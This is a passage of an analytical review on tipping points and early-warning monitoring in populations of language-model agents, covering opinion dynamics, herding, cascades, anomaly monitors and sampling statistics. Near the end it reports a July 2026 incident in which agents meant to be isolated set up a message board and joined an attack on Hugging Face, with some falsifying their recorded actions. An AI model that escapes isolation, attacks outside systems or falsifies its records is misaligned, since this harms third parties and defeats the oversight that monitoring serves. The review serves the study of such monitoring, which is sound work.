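P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

An agent with a positive h leans towards the first opinion and is undecided only when m = −h. If h = 0.2, the agent is undecided when the second opinion has a 60–40 majority. The researchers fitted the rule to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and it worked for almost all of them.

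When β is large and h small, a population can remain in a majority for the opinion its agents lean against. Such a state is metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances but a large enough random fluctuation can end it. It disappears at a fold bifurcation, where

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 3 this gives h = 0.43. Once the bias exceeds this value, a contrary majority can no longer persist, and the population always returns to the opinion the bias favours. The bias is therefore a control parameter, like phosphorus in the lake model.

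Fifty Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards gender self-identification. When 90 per cent started with biological sex classification, nearly every run stayed there. Gemma agents choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always returned to renewable energy. More than 60 per cent of Gemma's opinion pairs fell in the metastable region, as did about 60 per cent of Gemini's and 30 per cent of ChatGPT's. In tests that began with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side, the calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that returned.

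The populations also showed hysteresis. With Gemma's first pair, 35 committed agents shifted the 50 ordinary ones, which kept their new opinion after the committed agents were gone. "Misaligned" here means opposed to the opinion the group reaches when it starts evenly split, which may not be the one its developers intended. The agents only stated opinions, and agents with tasks to complete or facts to check might be harder to trap in a misaligned opinion.

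The rule shows how even a moderate bias could produce very unequal critical masses. If committed agents make up a share p of the population and support the first opinion, the others settle where

m = tanh[β(p + (1 − p)m + h)]

Solving this for β = 3 gives the share needed to overturn a majority for the second opinion.

| Bias h towards the committed agents' opinion | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% |
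| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0 | 24% |
| −0.2 | 36% |
| −0.4 | 48% |

With a bias of 0.4 between two opinions, tipping the population would thus take a committed minority of 2 per cent in one direction and 48 per cent in the other. Without a bias, the threshold is 24 per cent, which is close to Centola's result only because β is 3; at β = 2 it would be 16 per cent. The calculation can't reproduce the exact thresholds of the naming game, where agents remember encounters instead of seeing everyone's opinion.

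### Herding in an artificial music market

In these experiments, agents abandoned one established choice for another. Herding can also determine the outcome when no choice is established yet. In the original Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict in markets where people could see earlier download counts.

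In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for 13 language models. Agents chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing how many recommendations each song had. In 16 separate markets of 720 agents each, agents saw the number of recommendations so far, and eight of these markets also listed the most recommended songs first.

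When counts were visible, every model's recommendations moved away from the independent choices. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as among people when songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. In the markets sorted by popularity, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the independent choices did. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in these markets.

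People's markets also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The language models' markets showed no consistent correction, and the average change was close to zero in those sorted by popularity. But Hashemi and colleagues caution that people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. The agents' markets might also have corrected themselves if they had run longer.

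This evidence shows strong feedback but doesn't show that a threshold exists. Every market began with zero recommendations, so it had no established state that could lose stability. The outcome depended on chance near the start, and an early warning signal would have had little time to appear. A closer test would be to let one song become dominant, then gradually weaken the influence of the counts and see whether the song's lead collapses abruptly.

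### Does network structure matter?

Most of these experiments let any agent meet or observe any other. In practice, agents often communicate with only a few others, and two recent papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether this matters.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on different networks, using the response probabilities from the earlier PNAS study. When each agent had only four neighbours, one model took up to twelve times as long to reach agreement as when any two agents could meet. With 16 neighbours, it took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama, however, reached agreement faster on sparse networks for some word pairs.

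The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With "she" and "he", for example, "she" won every run among 100,000 agents that could all meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

Network structure had a much larger effect on the critical mass. On the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links. For most models, populations on networks were easier to tip than fully mixed ones, so thresholds measured in mixed populations may make a real system look safer than it is.

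In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight smaller models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view. He fitted a response rule to 73,080 exchanges and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the agents' final average confidence, which depended far more on the model and the wording of the messages. In real populations of 12 agents, changing the network shifted the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

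The two papers partly agree, since the network seldom changed the winning word in the naming game either. Dhayalkar's result also makes sense if most exchanges push confidence in the same direction. Small shifts would then add up to the same outcome on almost any connected network, and the population would have no second stable state to tip into. The naming game rewards agreement, which can make both words stable, so the network can have more effect on how hard it is to move the population from one word to the other.

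The two papers conflict mainly over committed agents. In Dhayalkar's simulations, making 10 per cent of the agents immovable changed the average confidence by at most 0.15 and often prevented agreement instead of producing a new one. But 10 per cent is below the 16 per cent median that Passaro and colleagues found for random placement, so even a population with a similar threshold might not have tipped. "Does not matter" is therefore too strong, because Dhayalkar's evidence supports it only for the average final belief of these models, not for the speed of agreement or the critical mass. Testing larger committed shares in different parts of the network, with the same agents and task, would show whether the two papers really disagree.

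## Testing the indicators on populations of AI agents

The experiments with language-model agents measured where a population tips, but not whether it recovers more slowly from small disturbances beforehand. For agents that follow the majority-force rule, theory gives a definite prediction about this recovery. The calculation below is not in the paper by De Marzo and colleagues, but it uses only their rule and the standard formulas for variance and autocorrelation.

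### What the majority-force rule predicts

Suppose that every agent sees all the others and updates its opinion once per round on average, at a random moment. The average opinion m then follows

dm/dt = −m + tanh(βm + h)

where β is the majority force and h the bias. (This h equals β times the bias in the original rule.) The slope of the right-hand side at a stable state gives the recovery rate:

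a = 1 − β(1 − m²)

The noise comes from the agents' random choices. In a population of N agents its strength is s² = 2(1 − m²)/N, so the variance is

V = s²/(2a) = (1 − m²)/(N·a)

In this example, β = 1.2 and most agents hold the first opinion while a growing bias pulls them towards the second. This majority disappears at a fold near h = −0.056. The table shows the approach to the fold, with autocorrelation measured once per round.

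| Bias h | Majority | Recovery rate | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Distance to the unstable state | Standard deviation, 50 agents | Standard deviation, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| −0.02 | 81% | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| −0.04 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| −0.05 | 75% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

By h = −0.04, the recovery rate has almost halved and the variance has more than doubled, while the majority has shrunk by only five percentage points. The standard early warning signals should therefore appear in a population like this.

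With 50 agents, however, the warning is of little use. At h = −0.04 their ordinary fluctuations reach almost as far as the unstable state, so they may change sides at any time. Even without a bias, the valley is so shallow that they would probably change sides about every hundred rounds. For 1,000 agents the unstable state is more than five standard deviations away, but the pull back towards the majority weakens on the way there, so at h = −0.04 they would still change sides by chance after one or two thousand rounds on average. Ten thousand agents would practically never do so.

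Early warning is also easier at a majority force of 1.2 than it would be for the many models that follow majorities much more strongly. At β = 3 the fold lies near h = −1.30, and without a bias even 50 agents would practically never change sides by chance. Nine tenths of the way to the fold, the recovery rate has fallen only from 0.97 to 0.54. The variance has grown about 27-fold, but mostly because a nearly unanimous population hardly fluctuates and dissent makes it noisier. The share of dissenters rises from about 0.25 to 4 per cent over the same range, so counting them would give an observer much the same warning.

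### Slow recovery in a community of GPT-4o agents

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in CIVA, a simulated community of AI agents. CIVA has three factories and usually starts with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each resident starts with about eight units of resources, uses about one a day and dies if it runs out. Residents can choose where to work, exchange messages, give resources away, attack one another or spend resources to create a new resident.

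The researchers changed the residents' values by adding a short statement to their prompts. Residents without benevolence, for example, read that they act "with indifference toward others' needs". When all 25 residents had this prompt, the population quickly collapsed.

To find the threshold, Zhang and colleagues started communities of 3 to 33 residents, gave each resident a 50 per cent chance of receiving the altered value, and calculated the average daily change in population at each size. The average change is zero at two sizes, a large, stable one and a smaller, unstable one below which the community tends to die out. They call the gap between these sizes the distance to the fold, but it is more precisely the community's ecological resilience, the same gap that Dai and colleagues measured in yeast.

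The relaxation times in the last column follow from the autocorrelations by the formula ρ = exp(−aΔ).

| Value removed | Gap, in residents | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

The narrower the gap, the higher the autocorrelation, as theory predicts. The four conditions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24, so the result is encouraging.

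The autocorrelations are hard to interpret. Three of the four imply relaxation times longer than the average CIVA run, which lasted 46 days. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the mean population but don't mention removing trends, and a community that grows from three residents towards its stable size has a strong trend. This slow growth is a kind of slow recovery, so the measure isn't meaningless, but it mixes recovery from a large initial displacement with recovery from the small daily disturbances that the theory is about. The analysis also left out every run that collapsed.

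The differences are also small. The researchers drew 5,320 pairs of successive days for each condition. Even if every pair were independent, the standard error of the baseline autocorrelation would be about 0.002. That is small enough to distinguish the communities without tradition from the baseline, and probably those without benevolence, but not those without power.

CIVA compares systems under different conditions, as the seagrass study did, so it also doesn't test a forecast. The prompts stayed the same throughout each run, so no community moved gradually towards a threshold, and nobody computed an alarm before a collapse. The share of residents with an altered value would be a natural control parameter. A separate experiment varied it and found some abrupt changes in how well the population held up. But with steps of 25 percentage points and three runs at each step, the results can't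 distinguish a threshold from a steep but smooth response.

### Forecasting a cascade from one agent's answers

If researchers have measured how a single agent responds, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game, they may be able to calculate where a population will tip without waiting for its fluctuations to grow.

Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using political posts spreading through simulated social networks. Each network had 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. An agent saw the post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined decided again whenever more of the accounts it followed shared the post.

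They first measured f(j, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when j of its k contacts have done so. An agent that has had a chance to decide at every count from 1 to j will have shared with probability

F(j, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))·(1 − f(2, k))· … ·(1 − f(j, k))

For example, if the probability is 0.1 after one contact has shared and 0.3 after two, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. A mean-field theory of cascades uses these values to predict the final number of sharers from any initial number. It also gives the tipping point, the fraction of initial sharers at which the post reaches at least half of the network.

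The predictions closely matched the behavior of the live populations, including their tipping points. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this match is less surprising because the agents had no memory and saw exactly the prompts used in the measurement. Even so, a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

The more useful finding is how badly the forecast failed when it ignored the number of contacts. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, they did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts produced errors in both directions:

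- On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged response predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. In the live populations it took between 6 and 15 per cent of the agents.
- For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the averaged response missed a large cascade altogether. Agents with few contacts were unusually willing to share this post, and the average hid that.

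Using the response measured in a single large group was generally even worse. Posts spread everywhere from the smallest start when Baumann and Starnini applied it to the fraction of contacts that had shared, but hardly spread at all when they applied it to the number of such contacts. The majority-force rule also comes from groups in which every agent sees all the others, so its β and h may give the wrong threshold for agents on a network.

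This kind of forecast is less reliable near the tipping point. If each extra sharer leads to λ others on average, it eventually adds 1/(1 − λ) sharers in total, as with failures in a power grid. As the system nears the tipping point, λ approaches 1, so a small error in the measured response becomes a large error in the forecast. The measurements also require many queries. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post, and that number grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Giving the agents memory or different personalities would require even more measurements.

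Variance and autocorrelation would help little in these cascades anyway. Agents can't unshare a post, so the population never returns to an earlier state, and a cascade may end within a few rounds.

### A monitor of messages and links

A monitor can look for any departure from normal behaviour instead of slow recovery. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, built such a monitor for teams of 12 to 15 agents working on long tasks. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the link between two agents more weight when their messages are similar and fluent. It then calculates the curvature of each link, which is positive when the two agents' neighbourhoods overlap heavily, as in an echo chamber, and negative when the link is a bottleneck.

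The monitor uses a neural network trained on normal runs to predict the next round's messages and curvatures. It raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds a set threshold, whether or not the team is near a bifurcation.

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on synthetic runs, some with attacks and others with ordinary problems such as delays, limited memory or overloaded agents.

| Measure | Message content only | Content and curvature |
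|---|---|---|
| AUC, attacks | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| AUC, ordinary failures | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Lead time, attacks | 5.8 rounds | 10.2 rounds |
| Lead time, ordinary failures | 0.4 rounds | 3.4 rounds |

The AUC values suggest that the structure of the conversation adds information. The lead times are much weaker evidence, because Luo and colleagues ignored all alarms raised before the attack or other problem began. A monitor that sounded constantly would therefore get the longest possible lead time. Luo and colleagues also define lead time as the interval before the first openly harmful message, but they report that the ordinary failures contained no such messages. It is therefore unclear what the 3.4 rounds refer to.

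The reported false-alarm rate is 7 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for curvature alone. The 7 per cent comes from stretches of normal conversation chosen for their high curvature. These are a hard test for curvature, but they do not give the false-alarm rate for a whole run. If each run contained ten such stretches and the errors were independent, about half of all healthy runs would trigger an alarm. If 1 per cent of runs fail, only about one alarm in eight would be true, even with a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent per run and a monitor that caught every failure.

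The 7 and 32 per cent figures are the only false-alarm rates in these studies, and neither is for variance or autocorrelation. None of the studies measured a missed-detection rate for those two indicators in a population of agents.

The time available for a warning probably differs greatly between systems. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied extreme events in three simulations run by language-model agents: an economy, a stock market and a social network. They replaced some of the agents' actions with safe ones, reran the simulation and calculated how much each action had contributed to the event. They then measured how much time was left when the contributions first added up to 90 per cent of the danger level that defined the event. Across five models, the average was 46 to 79 per cent of the whole period in the economy,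 3 to 22 per cent in the market and less than 2 per cent in the social network. If the contributions had built up steadily, about 10 per cent of the period would have been left. The contributions can be calculated only after the event, but they suggest that a monitor suited to the economy could easily be too slow for the social network.

### A test that would measure the error rates

The hysteresis experiment by De Marzo and colleagues is a good starting point for testing the indicators. They added committed agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones and gradually changed their number from 30 supporting one opinion, down to none, up to 30 supporting the other, and then back. The observed tipping points clustered around those calculated from β and h. But the researchers recorded the average opinion over only 25 steps at each setting, too few to estimate variance or autocorrelation. Their code is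 public, so others could repeat the experiment with longer records.

A test of the indicators should include both runs that end in a transition and runs in which an alarm would be wrong. The following groups of runs would cover the main causes of error.

| Group | What changes | Transition? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach | The share of committed agents rises slowly past the fold | Yes |
| Near miss | The share rises just as slowly but stops short of the fold | No |
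| No threshold | The share rises slowly, but the agents choose between opinions with only one stable state | No |
| Changing noise | The share stays fixed while a news feed shown to all agents becomes more erratic | No |
| Sudden shock | Many committed agents arrive at once | Yes |

The population should have at least 1,000 agents if the majority force is weak, because smaller populations would often change sides by chance. The researchers should choose the indicator, window, alarm threshold and time horizon using practice runs, then keep them fixed for the test runs. With 100 test runs in each group, they could measure a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent to within about 3 percentage points. They would need about 75 runs without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 4 per cent.

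Tests of variance and autocorrelation should compare them with two other methods on the same runs. One uses only the size of the majority, which may carry most of the information when agents conform strongly. The other forecasts transitions from the measured responses of single agents. If variance and autocorrelation don't predict transitions better than the size of the majority does, there is little reason to compute them.

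Small deliberate disturbances would show whether an alarm reflected a real loss of resilience, even if no transition followed. Agents are better suited to this test than lakes because researchers can save a population in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), copy it and disturb only the copies, so the original is unharmed if some copies tip. For the 1,000 agents in the first table at h = −0.04, switching 65 to the minority opinion for one round moves the average opinion by 0.13, about two standard deviations. Estimating the recovery rate from one such push gives an error of roughly 100 per cent, but averaging the recoveries of 100 copies reduces it to about 10 per cent. Researchers should push half of the copies in the opposite direction, because pushing them all towards the unstable state would exaggerate the slowing.

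Researchers should then repeat the test with agents that remember past exchanges, work on tasks and see only a few other agents. Agents without memory that follow the majority-force rule must recover from disturbances more slowly near a fold, so success with them would mostly confirm the mathematics of the rule. Memory could prolong disturbances and raise autocorrelation even in a population that has no threshold. The error rates would apply only to the models tested. The critical mass in the naming game varied widely between models, so an alarm tuned on one model could easily fail on its successor.

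## How much data fast agent systems require

A population of AI agents can log thousands of actions a minute, while a team sampling a lake may take one reading a day. Most of the extra measurements add little information about the recovery rate, because readings taken close together are nearly identical. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how long the record is compared with the relaxation time.

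### Why the sampling interval cancels out

Suppose an analyst takes n measurements, spaced Δ apart, over a total time T = nΔ. The estimated lag-1 autocorrelation ρ then has a standard error of about

√((1 − ρ²)/n)

a result that Yu (2012), in *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter*, traces back to Bartlett in 1946. Since ρ = exp(−aΔ), dividing this error by ρΔ gives the error in the recovery rate a. When the measurements are close together, ρ is near 1 and 1 − ρ² is about 2aΔ, so the standard error of a is

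√(2aΔ/n)/Δ = √(2a/T)

The interval Δ has dropped out. Measuring ten times as often gives ten times as many values, but the error stays the same. Dividing by a gives the relative error quoted earlier for passive records:

√(2/(aT))

Zhou and Yu (2010), in *Asymptotic Distributions of the Least Squares Estimator for Diffusion Processes*, derive the same result for long, densely sampled records. The product aT is the number of relaxation times in the record, so cutting the error from 20 to 10 per cent requires a record of 200 relaxation times instead of 50.

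Simulations agree with the formula. Strey (2018), in *Estimation of Parameters from Time Traces originating from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, simulated 1,000 records, each with 10,000 points spread over 100 relaxation times. The estimated relaxation times had a standard deviation of 13 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent predicted by the formula.

But sampling too rarely does harm. The table shows how much data an error of 20 per cent requires at different sampling intervals, using the full formula instead of the approximation for short intervals.

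| Interval, in relaxation times | Measurements needed | Length of record, in relaxation times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,050 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 553 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 154 | 124 |
| 2 | 335 | 670 |

Strey found that taking measurements 0.8 relaxation times apart gives the best estimate for a fixed number of measurements. This spacing is useful when each measurement takes significant effort, as when a monitor has to query every agent. If measurements are easy to take but time is short, about ten per relaxation time are enough.

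Very frequent sampling helps to estimate the strength of the noise. *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) points out that a continuous record of any length determines the noise strength, but the recovery rate stays uncertain until the record is long. A few seconds of fast logging could therefore be enough to detect that the disturbances had grown stronger, but not that recovery had slowed.

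### Telling 0.90 from 0.95

Suppose the autocorrelation of readings taken once a minute rises from 0.90 to 0.95, which means the recovery rate has halved. With 100 readings in each of two separate windows, the estimates have standard errors of 0.044 and 0.031, so their difference has a standard error of 0.054, which is larger than the 0.05 rise itself. An alarm set to sound in 5 per cent of stable records would detect this change only about 17 per cent of the time. With 1,000 readings in each window, it would detect the change about 85 per cent of the time.

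The window has to last 1,000 minutes. Sampling every six seconds would produce the 1,000 readings in 100 minutes, but the two autocorrelations would then be 0.990 and 0.995, and the gap between them would still be only about one standard error.

Short records also make systems look more stable than they are, because they bias the estimated autocorrelation downward. With n readings and a true autocorrelation of ρ, the estimate is too low by about 2ρ/n on average if the analyst knows the resting level, and by about (1 + 3ρ)/n (Kendall's 1954 formula) if the analyst has to estimate that level too. In the second case, 100 readings from a system with a true autocorrelation of 0.95 give an estimate of about 0.91 on average. A monitor that compared this estimate with an accurate baseline of 0.90 from a long record would barely register that the recovery rate had halved. Comparing windows of equal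 length avoids most of this problem, because the bias is similar in both.

The estimated recovery rate is correspondingly biased upwards, by about 2/T when the resting level is known. Yu simulated three years of daily data (756 readings) with a true recovery rate of 1 per year, and the average estimate was about 46 per cent too high. The bias depends on the length of the record, so more readings per day would not have removed it. The estimates are also skewed towards high values when recovery is slow, and Zhou and Yu cite a case where this persisted with 25,000 daily observations. The error formula therefore understates the error for short records.

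Many researchers compute the autocorrelation at many intervals and fit an exponential curve to the values by least squares, which understates these errors. When Strey did this with the simulated records, the average error calculated from the fits was 1.6 per cent in the relaxation time, but the estimates varied by 39 per cent.

### A slow and a fast population

A monitor's ability to detect slowing down depends mainly on how long the system takes to reach the threshold, divided by its relaxation time. For a fold, if conditions change steadily, the recovery rate averages 93 per cent of its starting value in the first quarter of the approach and 61 per cent in the third. Suppose a monitor compares these two quarters, leaving the last quarter for a response, and is set to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of stable records. To detect nearly nine approaches in ten, it needs about 260 relaxation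 times in each quarter, so the whole approach has to last about 1,000 relaxation times. If the approach lasts 100 relaxation times, the monitor detects only about one in five. A model fitted to the whole record would need less data, but tracking several variables at once would need more, as Du Plessis and colleagues note.

Under the majority-force rule, a group of 10,000 agents with a majority force of 1.2 will practically never change sides by chance alone, and its relaxation time is about three rounds. Suppose the agents are purchasing assistants that each reconsider a preferred supplier once an hour, so the relaxation time is about three hours. If a bias towards a rival supplier grows over six months until the majority collapses, the approach lasts some 1,400 relaxation times. A monitor would have a good chance of detecting the slowdown about six weeks before the collapse.

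If the agents reconsider once a second and the same bias builds up within a minute, the approach to the transition lasts only about 19 relaxation times. A log with a reading every millisecond would contain 60,000 readings, but the alarm would sound hardly more often than in a stable population.

Fast agents are hard to monitor when the conditions around them also change fast. If the bias instead took six months to build up among them, every hour of the log would contain more than 1,000 relaxation times, and the slowdown in their recovery would be easy to measure. The simulated bee colony had the opposite problem, needing about 1,600 days of data because it recovered slowly.

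### Why 10,000 agents are not 10,000 observations

The formula √(2/(aT)) doesn't contain the number of agents. The average opinion fluctuates less in a larger population, but the deviations the analyst uses to measure the decay rate shrink in the same proportion as the noise. An interacting population of any size provides only one record.

Separate populations do add data. Ten independent populations recorded for 20 relaxation times each have the same random error as one recorded for 200, although averaging them doesn't remove the bias of short records. But populations built on the same language model are unlikely to be fully independent, because the agents may react in the same way to the same news, prompt or software fault. If the disturbances to any two of K populations have a correlation of r, the K recovery estimates are worth only about

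K/(1 + (K − 1)r²)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty populations count as about four.

### What to log

An analyst needs more than a record of the quantity that might tip, because several harmless changes can imitate slowing down.

| What to log | What the analyst can then check for |
|---|---|
| Actions | Changes in messages that never affected behaviour |
| Messages, with sender and recipients | Changes in which agents are connected |
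| Timestamps | Faster activity that resembles slower recovery |
| Identities, with times of joining and leaving | New members that shift the average |
| Model versions and prompts | An update that changed how agents respond |
| External load, such as new tasks, outages and shared news | Stronger or longer disturbances from outside |

Timestamps matter because agents act at irregular moments. Suppose a population recovers at a rate of 0.1 per minute and an analyst takes one reading per message. With a message every five minutes, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.61. If traffic increases to a message every minute, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90, although the population is just as stable. The analyst can avoid this false warning by estimating the recovery rate a from exp(−aΔ), where Δ is the actual time between each pair of readings. *Effect of sampling on the estimation of drift parameter*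 (2013) notes that researchers use such continuous-time models for irregular observations.

Changing membership causes a similar error. If 80 of 100 agents favour one option and another 100 agents arrive, of whom 40 favour it, the share in favour drops at once from 80 to 60 per cent. Variance and autocorrelation then rise in any window that contains the drop. Following only the agents present throughout the window removes this effect, as long as the newcomers haven't influenced them. After a model update, the analyst should start a new baseline, because the old recovery rate may no longer apply.

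### Price jumps that last milliseconds

Trading algorithms show how short the available time can be. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues studied share prices recorded to the millisecond in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, whereas the flash crash of May 2010 took about half an hour.

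Johnson and colleagues suggest that market information takes at least 2 milliseconds to update. Even if prices recovered that quickly, 1,000 relaxation times would take two seconds, 80 times as long as one of these crashes. A warning might still have been possible, because the market could have been losing stability for minutes beforehand. But the data contained prices without traders' identities, so an analyst could have computed an indicator only from price movements, which have no clear resting level.

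The missing identities also make it hard to tell what caused the jumps. In a model by Johnson and colleagues, N agents choose from a set of strategies. When there are more strategies than agents, price fluctuations grow roughly as √N, as they would if the agents chose independently. When there are fewer strategies than agents, many agents act together and the fluctuations grow in proportion to N. Agents that share a language model could act together in the same way.

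In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events they studied. Such an order is a sudden shock, so there may be no slowing down to detect beforehand. They also found that large orders and price jumps were more common during the financial crisis, so a monitor might be able to identify risky days even if it can't predict individual jumps. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends the comparison to 2014 and 2021 and still treats the causes as disputed.

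### The agents' message board of July 2026

The best record so far of a large, unplanned population of language-model agents comes from a security incident. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

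An analyst could have computed indicators from the number of messages per hour, the number of active agents or the share of messages on each topic. The record is unusually rich, but it has most of the weaknesses that a good log would avoid:

- The transcripts gave the start and end of each agent's run but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed those times and checked the method against exact times for 20 actions.
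- Some transcripts lacked recent activity because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and about 7 per cent contained actions that the agents had falsified.
- One agent accidentally posted under another's name. By 13 July at least 19 agents had published keys for signing messages.
- OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth in traffic came from outside the population.
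- About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model, so their behaviour was probably far from independent.

Growth in traffic alone could have produced a false warning. The board received about 63,000 messages other than files in roughly 120 hours, or about nine a minute. If messages arrive at random, counts per minute that average nine have a standard deviation of three, and this noise hides much of any slow variation. As traffic grows, the noise shrinks relative to the average, so the measured autocorrelation can rise without any loss of stability.

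The main message board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and an agent first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July. Hourly counts would have provided only 54 values before that point. An approach lasting 1,000 relaxation times would have fit into those 54 hours only if the relaxation time was about three minutes or less. Nobody has measured the relaxation time, but in one case an agent copied another's new way of organising messages about seven minutes after it appeared. If the relaxation time was also seven minutes, the whole period contained about 460 relaxation times, and the population was still forming during much of it.

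The attack then spread faster. By 16:00 on 11 July, most messages on the board concerned Hugging Face. These 11 hours would have contained only about 100 relaxation times. The spread also followed the sudden discovery of a working way into the company's servers rather than any known gradual change, so theory gives little reason to expect slowing down beforehand.

Counting messages would have given a much earlier sign of trouble. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. The agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so anyone monitoring the board could have raised an alarm two days before the attack without estimating a recovery rate.

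## When the monitored agents see the warning

Unlike lakes, depositors, traders and AI agents may change their behaviour when they see a warning. A warning is self-defeating if people's response to it prevents the transition, as can happen when drivers hear a forecast of a traffic jam and choose another road. It is self-fulfilling if their response causes the transition. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Du Plessis and colleagues add that in financial systems, knowledge of a coming transition can do damage long before the transition itself.

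According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the problem, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the outcome. Three later scholars replied that a forecaster can account for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose a lake has a 60 per cent chance of collapse if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough action to lower the chance by half a point. A forecast of 40 per cent is then correct, because it lowers the chance by 20 points, to 40 per cent.

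This works if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. It fails if, for example, managers act only on forecasts of at least 50 per cent and acting cuts the risk from 60 to 10 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, because nobody acts on it, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high, because managers do. In other cases, more than one forecast can be correct. A bank might survive if its published failure risk is 5 per cent but collapse if it is 90 per cent, so either forecast would come true. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but also that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

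Performative prediction, which Perdomo and others formalised in 2020, is the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. Let D(θ) be the data that arise when people use a forecasting model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged:

θ = the value of θ′ that minimises the average error of model θ′ on D(θ)

A model is stable when it fits the world it has helped to create, even if the bank has failed in that world. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a proof by Farina and Perdomo that a random mixture of models can be stable even when people's reactions change abruptly. The learner may have to deploy many models to find that mixture, which is hardly practical when each failure means losing a bank or a lake.

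### A model of agents that react to variance

The following model is an original illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose that a system would recover at rate a if nobody watched its variance. Part of that recovery comes from the agents' own effort, such as traders who buy when prices dip. With an effective recovery rate r, the variance is s²/(2r). If agents withdraw effort in proportion to the variance they observe, with a sensitivity c, then

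r = a − c·s²/(2r) = a − k/r, where k = c·s²/2

Multiplying by r gives r² − ar + k = 0, and the stable solution is

r = (a + √(a² − 4k))/2

This solution exists only if a is at least 2√k, so with k = 0.04 the stable state disappears at a = 0.4 instead of a = 0. If agents add effort when variance rises, the sign of k changes and r = (a + √(a² + 4k))/2, which is positive even at a = 0.

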